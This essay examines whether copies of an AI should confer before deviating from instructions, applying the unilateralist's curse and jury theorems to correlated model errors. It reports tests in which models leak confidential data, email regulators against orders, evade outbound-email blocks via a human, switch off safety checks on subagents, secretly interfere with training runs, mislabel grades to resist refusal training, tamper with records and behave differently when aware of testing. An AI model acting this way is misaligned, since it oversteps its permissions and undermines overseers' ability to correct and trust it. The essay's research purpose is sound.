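# Should copies of an AI confer before deviating from orders? The unilateralist's curse and the risk of collusion

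## What is the unilateralist's curse, and does it arise among copies of one AI?

The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning agents can each take a step without the others' consent. If they disagree about whether the step is a good idea, the one with the highest opinion of it goes ahead, so the step happens more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem and gave it a simple mathematical form. Their cases concern humans. In one, a team of scientists disagrees about whether to publish a dangerous discovery. In another, any one of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols.

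Copies of an AI may be in the same position. Developers run one model in many sessions at once, and some of those sessions can send email, post messages or change files. Each running session is an instance, or copy, of the model. All instances share the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), but they see different inputs. The overseers are the humans entitled to instruct, check, correct and stop the AI. An instance deviates when it departs from its instructions on its own judgment, by refusing a task, reporting something to outsiders or intervening in the work itself.

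An obvious way to guard against one mistaken copy is to let the copies confer before any of them deviates. But copies that can restrain one another may also be able to collude against the people they answer to. Whether conferring is worth that risk depends partly on whether the unilateralist's curse arises among copies at all.

Suppose a drug company uses 500 copies of an AI to sort and summarise its documents, and many of them come across what looks like faked safety data from a clinical trial. Each copy has an email tool, so any one of them could write to the regulator. The company is both the overseer and the suspect, so it is less obvious than usual that a copy should ask its overseer what to do.

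The developer Anthropic tried a version of this with a single copy in 2025. *Uh-Oh*, a post on the Radical Compliance blog for corporate compliance officers, describes how testers placed the model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated pharmaceutical company, gave it data that suggested fraud in a clinical trial, and told it to act boldly in service of its values. The model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and copied the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news outlet ProPublica.

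Nobody can unsend an email like that. It may save lives if the data were faked, but if the copy misread a badly labelled spreadsheet, an innocent company faces an investigation even though the other 499 copies read the same files and saw nothing wrong.

### The mathematics

Let V* be the true value of the step to the common good, positive if the step does more good than harm. None of the N agents knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, independent of the other agents' errors, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is x or less.

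Now suppose the step is harmful, so V* is below zero. An agent wrongly favours it when its error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*).

An agent rightly holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case V* = −1, with errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the step's harm is about the size of a typical error in estimating its value. A single agent mistakes the step for a good one 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The second column of figures below applies the same formula to a much worse step, V* = −3, which a single agent would almost never mistake for a good one.

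| Number of agents | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 74% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for AI. Human groups in this position are often small, such as a laboratory, a cabinet or twenty nations, but a company can run a thousand copies of a model. Even if each copy avoids a blunder 99.9% of the time, at least one of the thousand will probably make it. N also counts sessions over time. If a copy decides on Monday not to report what it read in a file, Tuesday's copy may have no memory of that decision and will consider the same file again.

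In the model, the curse arises even though every agent wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. The bias appears only in the group's decision, which depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of the goods wins them and overpays.

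Extra agents help when the step really is good. At V* = +1, the formula gives a lone agent an 84% chance of acting, and with five agents the chance that at least one acts is 99.99%. So five hundred copies that can all write to the regulator will rarely let a real fraud pass. How much harm the curse does overall depends on how many of the apparent frauds are real, how bad a false report is compared with a missed one, and whether anyone can reverse the step. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversible acts also suffer from the curse, in a milder form, because people waste effort undoing them or get into a tug-of-war.

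### When one agent can spoil a joint effort

The curse also arises when an effort needs everyone's participation, because a single pessimist can stop it. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Their modern example is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If the effort is worth +1, each agent wrongly objects 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five agents does so is again 58%.

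The spoiler version could arise among copies if twelve of them were each assigned one part of a program that needs all twelve parts, and one refused because it mistook a harmless project for a weapon. But overseers, unlike the Security Council, can give the missing part to a fresh copy. One copy's refusal is a veto only if the overseers treat it as one, or if the copy has also locked or damaged something.

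An overseer with bad intentions can use the same remedy, starting fresh copies until one agrees to help. One copy's help is enough to cause the harm, so the most compliant copy decides the outcome for all of them. This is the original curse again, except that the copy that causes the damage is the one that obeyed when it should have deviated.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for agents who recognise that they are in this position. Under this principle, each agent should act alone, or block the group's action alone, less often than its own judgment would suggest. The reduction should be just large enough to remove the group's bias if everyone followed the principle. Agents may still act alone sometimes, but a drawback is that some admired whistleblowers would have violated the principle.

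They describe three routes to compliance:

- Deliberation: the agents share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts, in the hope that the disagreement goes away.
- Adjusting one's own estimate: each agent asks what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, and acts only if the answer is still positive.
- Deferring in action: each agent keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a law, an institution, a chosen member or a majority vote.

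Agents must communicate to deliberate, but they can use adjustment without communicating, as long as each has some idea of how many others there are. Deference requires communication if the agents hold a vote, but not if they obey an existing rule.

### Many copies, one act; many copies, many cases

People easily mistake the effect of an error rate multiplied by volume for the curse, because the arithmetic is nearly identical. Suppose a million copies work for a million different customers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting its own customer to the police. The chance of at least one false report is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

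In the drug company, five hundred copies judge one question, and one answer settles it for everybody. The other 499 judgments are evidence about that question, so pooling them can help. The million copies, by contrast, judge a million separate questions. A Leeds copy's judgment of its customer's accounts tells a copy in Lima almost nothing about a different customer's accounts, so it would be useless for all million to confer. A lower error rate would help, as would a second look at each case by someone who can see that case. The harm also adds up differently, because every false police report has a new victim, while a second email to the regulator about the same trial does little damage beyond the first.

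Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, contains a real figure of the second kind. Monitoring of the company's internal use found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launched subordinate agents with the checks switched off, in order to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That rate is low, but it would still allow up to a thousand such events in ten million outputs. A vote among copies would not affect this rate unless several copies faced the same choice.

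*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems inside AI companies report misconduct, warns that systems with less context than employees might raise so many false alarms that they drown out the real ones. False alarms about different matters are a problem of volume, but the unilateralist's curse arises if a hundred copies read the same suspicious commit and one of them calls a journalist.

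### Do models really deviate?

The test that produced the letter to the Food and Drug Administration strongly encouraged the model to write it. Later tests varied the conditions that encouraged whistleblowing. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and the software around a second model, and a third model grades the transcript. In one set of tests, the second model worked for a fictional organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. The grader scored attempts to blow the whistle from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 in the full scenario and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 0.25. Scores fell when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) no longer gave the model freedom to act, when the leadership was not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less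 serious. Without the freedom to act, GPT-5 scored below 0.05.

The most telling result for the curse is a side finding that models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that the testers had deliberately made innocent, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the sea. These reports had a negative V* because they could only do damage. The models had apparently responded to the outline of a scandal story without checking its content.

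Models may also report users without being told to. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 330 workplace scenarios. In one, managers at a battery maker look for ways to avoid the word "fire" in a notice to retailers. Six of the ten models reported users to someone else unprompted, and several did so in 3% to 30% of cases. In several cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reported the deployer to outside regulators by email, after inferring from its system prompt that the organisation was spying on its staff.

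The most useful evidence on copies comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), because it ran each model through the same scenario twenty times. In one scenario, an AI company publishes a safety result that its own files appear to contradict, and the leadership tells the model to drop the matter. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, six other models each did so in 1 of 20, and six more never did, for a total of 9 leaks in 260 runs.

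Most copies held back, but at a leak rate of 3 in 20, the chance that at least one of ten copies of Opus 4.7 would leak after independently coming across those files is 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate for that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, which puts the ten-copy chance between roughly 40% and 99%. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates do not describe ordinary office work. They are also rates of deviation rather than error, since the model's concern in this scenario was legitimate.

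A model may also behave differently in any of these tests if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little indication of the direction in which this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the true rate of deviation could be higher or lower than the tests suggest.

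Developers do not want this behaviour. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which asks for the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. The behaviour appears to have become more selective. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company says it saw whistleblowing only where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm, though it still called the behaviour unintended. A model that always kept to these rules would never face the decision about the regulator. It could still refuse to continue, however, and training might not make every model keep to the rules.

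### Do copies meet the conditions?

The curse needs agents with a common aim, each able to act alone, whose errors are at least partly independent.

Copies probably meet the first condition, a shared aim, better than most human groups do. Because they come from the same training, they are less likely than twenty nations to have different aims. Their aims can still differ somewhat because operators give them different instructions. A copy working for the finance department may weigh a leak differently from one working for the auditors. A shared aim can also be bad. If all the copies share an aim that their overseers do not, the problem is no longer the curse, and pooling the copies' judgment better would make it worse.

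The people who deploy a copy can limit its ability to act alone, for example by blocking outgoing email so that it cannot write to a regulator, but a copy can sometimes get around such limits. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe at greatest length, the simulated company had blocked the outside email of a Claude Opus 4.5 copy and barred it from posting in a channel shared with other companies. The copy gave the evidence to a worried junior employee and drafted a message, which she posted. Agents also reach real outsiders by accident or confusion. According to an AFP report in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), authorities said in October 2026 that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from creating accounts, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive. Nothing indicates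 that the model was trying to expose a crime.

Copies differ from people most in how independently they decide. If a thousand copies had the same weights and the same input, and their software always picked the model's most probable next word, they would all produce the same text. They would in effect make one decision, so the chance of a wrongful report would be p rather than 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, and there would be no curse.

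In real deployments, however, copies can reason differently. Software usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so two copies' reasoning can diverge early and stay different. Copies also see different information. One opens the suspicious spreadsheet first, while another opens the lawyer's memo that explains it. Mistakes from either source are private errors, specific to one instance. Shared errors are those that all copies make because they have the same weights, training or input.

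A second scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows how differently copies of one model can act. The founder of a failing start-up asks an AI agent on his laptop to help close the company, and the files reveal that he has paid himself $35,000 and is hiding it from investors. In some runs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him, and in another it refused to send a misleading notice. In a third case it passed facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors while he was away. The weights and scenario were the same in every run, though the conversations unfolded differently. A founder who can start over with fresh copies is also more likely to find one that will help him. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, so if he could start over twice, and the runs were independent, he would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one copy to tamper with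 them.

In a third scenario, the copies behaved almost uniformly. An AI laboratory planned to train a model in a way that Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to, and Gemini interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 attempts, 11 times in secret. Changing an input that all copies share can also change how the whole population behaves. When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview, acting as a grader, that an accurate label would help train refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 calls. When they reversed the stated consequence, it gave the wrong label in 17%.

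Most cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose half the variance in each copy's error comes from a part common to all copies and half from a private part, with V* still at −1. A single copy still errs 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five copies acts is now 41%, compared with 58% for fully independent agents and 16% for perfect duplicates. Having the same weights therefore weakens the curse without removing it. In this model, as long as some private error remains, each additional copy pushes the chance of a wrongful act closer to certainty, though more slowly than it would among independent agents.

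## Does a vote among copies remove the curse?

A majority vote corrects the curse when its cause is errors that individual copies make independently, but it can't correct an error that most of the copies share. Measurements of language models suggest that when one copy gets a question wrong, the others usually do too. A vote can still prevent a lot of harm, especially in a large population of copies, but a lopsided result is much weaker evidence that the majority is right than it would be if the copies erred independently.

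### The median instead of the highest estimate

Suppose five copies at the drug company estimate the value of writing to the regulator at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.4. If each can act alone, the fifth sends the email, but if they vote and abide by the result, nobody does. A majority of five favours a step only when the third-highest estimate, the median, is above zero, so a wildly optimistic copy has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one.

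In the model of the curse with V* = −1 and independent errors, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, which is enough to make a harmful step look slightly good. The median estimate is right on average. The chance of a wrongful act falls from 58% when any of the five can act to 3% under majority rule. When the step is good, with V* = +1, the majority approves it 97% of the time, which is more often than a lone agent would and only slightly less often than when any of the five can act.

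Bostrom and colleagues compared the expected payoffs of several remedies for a group of five. Majority voting did almost as well as an agent who knows the action's true value, V*, would. They expect a vote to reduce a systematic bias in the group only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

A simple majority is not always the best threshold. If a false report would do far more harm than a missed fraud, the rule could require four votes out of five. Requiring all five is usually too strict because it gives each copy a veto. At V* = +1, five independent copies would unanimously approve the good step only 42% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) estimated the benefit of a better threshold using 174,384 yes-or-no judgments from 28 language models. Choosing the threshold according to the costs of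 the two mistakes cut the expected loss by 13% compared with majority rule, and also allowing for correlated errors cut it by another 3 percentage points.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, then the chance that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

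Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem, because as a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate but its highest estimate becomes less accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can fail the independence condition even when the voters do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but two jurors who hear the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake. Shared concepts, methods and surroundings (such as a noisy courtroom) have a similar effect. Copies of an AI share all of these, as well as the same weights.

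If we hold the common causes fixed, the voters' errors may well be independent, but the theorem's other condition can fail. Jurors who have all heard the same lying witness, for example, are each probably more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore make a weaker assumption, that circumstances help the voters at least as often as they mislead them to the same degree. For example, cases in which each voter has a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as cases in which each has a 40% chance. They prove that large crowds are then fallible but better than small groups. If circumstances always push voters towards either the right or the wrong answer, then as the crowd grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that circumstances favour the truth.

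Other theorists describe the dependence by the correlation between each pair of voters, as Ladha did in a 1992 model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. A standard formula, which *Odds Law* (2026) derives, converts n voters with correlation γ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

As n grows, this number approaches 1/γ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

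The formula describes how much the share of votes fluctuates, but groups with the same fluctuation can differ in how often the majority is right. Suppose three voters are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two voters' errors. The majority is wrong three times in four if the number of wrong voters is always zero or two, but one time in four if it is always one or three. Pairwise correlations are identical in the two cases, so measuring them cannot distinguish one case from the other.

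### Five copies that sometimes share an error

A toy model, invented for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what sharing does to both the curse and the vote. Five copies consider a harmful step. With probability c they all make one judgment between them, which is wrong with probability p. Otherwise they judge independently, and each is wrong with probability p. If any copy can act alone, the chance of a wrongful act is

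P(any) = c·p + (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − p)^N].

Under majority rule it is

P(majority) = c·p + (1 − c)·M,

where M is the chance that more than half of N independent copies are wrong. For N = 5,

M = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.1, M is 0.9%. The last two columns below apply the same formulas to a thousand copies.

| Chance of a shared judgment, c | At least one of 5 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | At least one of 1,000 wrong | Majority of 1,000 wrong |
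|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 0.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 0.6 | 22.4% | 6.3% | 46% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 13.1% | 9.1% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When copies share errors, the curse is weaker and voting reduces the risk less. With five fully independent copies, voting cuts the risk by a factor of nearly fifty. At c = 0.9 it cuts the risk by less than a third, and at c = 1 there is no curse and the vote changes nothing. Both formulas include the term c·p, which does not depend on N, so adding voters cannot bring the risk below c·p.

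In a large population, a vote lowers the risk by almost exactly 1 − c. At c = 0.9 the reduction is still 10 percentage points, so a company with a thousand copies gains more from a vote than a company with five.

The toy model makes voting look better than it is, because it gives every independent copy the same 10% error rate on every question. Real questions vary, and a model will get some of them wrong most of the time. Voting makes errors more likely on those questions, because it amplifies whichever answer the copies tend to favor. If each copy has a 70% chance of misjudging a particular file, a lone copy is right 30% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, and a majority of a thousand is almost never right.

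In repeated runs by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked at a rate of 3 in 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a training run at a rate of 19 in 20. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five copies of Claude leaks is 56%, but the chance that a majority would choose to is under 3%, so a vote would have stopped most of the leaks. It would have stopped almost none of the sabotage, because a majority of five copies of Gemini would vote to interfere 99.9% of the time.

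### How often copies of one model err together

Li and Hai tested 28 models on a task similar to the yes-or-no question that the copies at the drug company face. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Each model judged every item three times with random sampling, so the three runs are comparable to three copies with the same input.

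Li and Hai assumed that each vote depends on a hidden, continuous score, and estimated how strongly those scores are correlated when the right answer is held fixed. Between runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three runs was barely better than a single run. Correlations between hidden scores are higher than correlations between errors, and the toy model's c is the correlation between errors. In a different set of models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 for the hidden scores and 0.53 for the errors.

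Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate of an infinitely large majority. If each voter is right with probability a, and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the remaining error is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the earlier case in which copies share half the variance in their errors and a single copy errs 16% of the time, infinitely many voters would still err 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.84 they would err 14% of the time, so almost the whole benefit of voting disappears.

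Voting among repeated runs also didn't help in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), where three runs of a Gemini model answered questions about things a video implies but doesn't show. Their majority answer scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of an ordinary single run. Two or more runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one thing twice because it appeared in two shots, and the wrong answer then won the vote.

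Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions with four options. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and on 48% of those questions the agreed answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, so the error rate is out of date, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

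Longer reasoning makes errors rarer, but the errors that remain are more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, without changing the weights. Each version answered every problem eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the larger model, the match rate rose from 30% to 49% on a set of open-ended maths problems and from 61% to 74% on four-option science questions.

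On the maths problems, though, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting did better here than in Li and Hai's results, probably partly because of the form of the question. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are right and the five wrong ones all differ, the right answer wins. A copy deciding whether to email a regulator has only two options, so every mistaken vote counts towards the same side.

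Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave copies of a model different instructions to make them differ, but their scores barely changed. The test was a maths competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and eight attempts at each. With identical prompts, an open-weight OpenAI model scored 39.3 on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts, which told the model to start with small cases or work backwards on some attempts, scored 40, 40 and 38.

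The competition scores suggest that rewording the instructions is not enough to turn copies into useful additional voters. Nitarach attributes this to the attempts already being uncorrelated, since every correlation in the paper is negative. But the paper calculates each correlation from a single problem, using that problem's own success rate. The formula then always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, regardless of which attempts succeeded, so the negative values are no evidence that copies fail on different problems.

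These studies probably overstate how alike the copies at the drug company would be, because every run received the same question and material, while deployed copies often do not. They also test factual and mathematical judgment, and a model's errors about whether to disobey could be more or less alike than its errors about facts or math.

### Would a mixture of models be better?

Overseers could include other models in the vote. Different models err more independently than copies of one model, though by less than one might expect. In Li and Hai's data, the hidden scores of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.84 for repeated runs of one model.

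*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

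Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time by chance. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

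where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The similarity of models from different developers rose with their capability, and Goel and colleagues warn that this could undermine juries made up of several models.

Studies from 2026 confirm that warning. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

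In a mixed panel, weaker members can also outvote the strongest one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Copies of one model are about equally competent, so this problem hardly arises for them. Overseers who add a weaker model for variety have to weigh the gain in independence against the loss of accuracy.

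Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why variety may buy so little. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each err 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, respectively, when they used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The measured rate of joint error was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with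 8.4%.

Some errors remain no matter which models are combined. Chen gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 problems every model was wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers could have been right. This 5.2% rate of joint failure was more than twice that expected from the pairwise correlations.

### Who should vote?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a voting rule that gives a vote to every agent able to take the step. This group is often easy to identify, and at the drug company it would be the 500 copies with an email tool, but most of them may never have opened the trial data. If only 20 copies have read the suspicious files, the other 480 would be voting on little more than a general reluctance to send such emails, and could outvote the 20 even if their concern was well-founded. If only the 20 vote, the voters are better informed, but their decision depends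 on fewer files.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a problem with their own rule. Some agents can take a step only because they already favoured it and prepared for it, while others thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. The same selection could skew a vote among copies. Suppose the company blocks outside email and a few copies find a way around the block because they want to write to the regulator. A vote limited to copies that can send the email would exclude those that respected the block.

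Agents that would ignore the result should arguably also be excluded from the vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Letting it vote seems unfair to the four that have agreed to be bound. With copies, the larger worry is that a vote removes the curse only if the losing side complies. If each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance of sending the email despite the verdict, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Unless something other than the copies' own restraint enforces the result, compliance depends on the most stubborn copy, just as the original decision depended on the most optimistic one.

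A wider vote might include everyone the step affects. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, two of the three agents who can act are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. An email about faked safety data affects patients, employees and the company's owners, none of whom could vote in a poll of copies. Such a poll can show what the model tends to conclude, but it gives the copies no authority to overrule the overseers. A vote in favour could even prompt hundreds of copies to act at once, which could do far more harm than one mistaken email.

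### A million copies are not a million witnesses

A million copies of an AI that read the same spreadsheet are closer to one witness answering the same question a million times than to a million independent witnesses. Each additional answer reveals a little more about how the model tends to read that spreadsheet, but nothing more about whether the spreadsheet is genuine.

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems for the same reason. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Li and Hai show that a proposal can even be less likely to be good after unanimous approval than after a narrower majority. This can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because a unanimous "yes" then often reflects a shared mistake.

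The number of ballots also depends on how many sessions somebody chooses to run. An operator who wants a particular verdict can start more copies with instructions that favour it, and a copy that can launch subordinate agents may be able to add voters itself. Counting one vote per separate body of evidence would be harder to manipulate than counting one per session, though somebody would have to decide which bodies count as separate.

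One planted file can influence many votes. Jury theorists have modeled an "opinion leader" whom every other voter follows with some probability, and a forged memo in a shared folder could have the same effect. Suppose a forger wants the drug company reported for a fraud that never happened, and the memo convinces each copy that reads it with probability 0.3. If any of five readers can act alone, the forger succeeds 83% of the time. Requiring a majority vote reduces this to 16%, and with hundreds of readers it falls almost to zero. But if the memo convinces each reader with probability 0.7, the forger wins a vote of five 84% of the time, and adding readers raises that chance. A vote among many copies therefore protects well against a forgery that fools fewer than half of them, but hardly at all against one that fools more than half.

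The forger does not have to reach every copy. If 40% of the voters read the memo and all of them believe it, the forger needs only one in six of the others to make the same mistake independently. A guilty company could also plant a reassuring memo to get the copies to vote down a report that ought to go out.

### Voting without contact

The copies can vote without talking to one another. Somebody puts the same question to each copy separately, and a person or a simple program counts the answers. Most of the experiments above worked this way. The counting program could hold back an email to the regulator until enough copies approved it, which would also stop the stubborn copy that ignores the result from sending it anyway. Who controls the program or counts the votes matters, especially if those people work for the company under suspicion.

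Separate voting keeps one persuasive copy from swaying the others and gives the copies no direct way to plan anything else together, but it does not make their votes independent. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously advised buying 97% of the time, and together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The record covers nine months in one market, and the 1.03 figure mainly reflects shared optimism, since models that all say "buy" are bound to be right or wrong together. Still, the models agreed this often despite having different developers and no contact with each other.

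A vote also leaves out the voters' reasons. If one copy has read the lawyer's memo that explains the strange data, and four have seen only the data, the best-informed copy loses four to one. It could change the result only by telling the others what it knows, which would require some form of discussion.

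## Does discussion among copies improve on a vote?

Discussion can improve on a vote when copies have seen different evidence, because it lets them weigh all of it together. When they have seen the same material, experiments suggest that discussion adds little and can make the group less accurate. Working in a team can also make each copy less likely to look for problems or deal with them.

### Three copies, three documents

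Suppose three of the drug company's copies each ask whether somebody faked the trial data. Before they open the files, they put the odds of fraud at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. All three then read the same suspicious record, which is 18 times as likely to turn up with fraud as without it. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 18 to 3, or 6 to 1.

Each copy has also read one document that the other two haven't seen. One found a note about a mislabelled batch, another a report of a software fault, and the third an outside audit. Each document points towards innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Working alone, each copy therefore reaches odds of

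1/3 × 18 × 1/3 = 2,

or 2 to 1 in favour of fraud. If a copy votes to report whenever fraud is more likely than not, all three vote to write to the regulator. But if they show one another their documents, the odds become

1/3 × 18 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

The probability of fraud is then only 18%, and they should not report. A stricter voting threshold would not have helped, because the vote was unanimous.

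Swapping opinions without the documents could make things worse. Each copy's reading multiplied its odds by 6. A copy that treated the other two opinions as independent evidence would count the suspicious record three times, multiplying by 6 each time, and reach odds of 72 to 1.

Discussion can also uncover a fraud that a vote would miss. If all three copies had read the same reassuring memo, with a ratio of 1/2, and each had found a different suspicious invoice, with a ratio of 3, each alone would put the probability of fraud at 33% and vote against reporting. After sharing the invoices, they would put it at 82%.

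These sums assume that if we already knew whether there was fraud, finding one document would not change the chance of finding the others. If all three exculpating documents only repeat an assurance from the same trial manager, they count as one document, the odds stay at 2 to 1, and the copies should report after all. The copies therefore need to discuss where each document came from as well as what is in it.

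Bostrom and colleagues regard collective deliberation of this kind as a first line of defence against the curse, but they list its limits. Communication takes time and money, and the agents may be unable to find one another. Sharing the information may itself be the disputed step, as when one copy has read a confidential legal memo that the others have no right to see. People also often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Copies with the same weights may disagree less often, but their agreement could be a shared error.

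### Do models tell one another what they know?

Psychologists call a problem like the three documents a hidden profile, because the facts everyone has favour the wrong answer and the facts that favour the right one are scattered across the group. Human groups handle such problems badly. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everybody already had than on facts only one member had.

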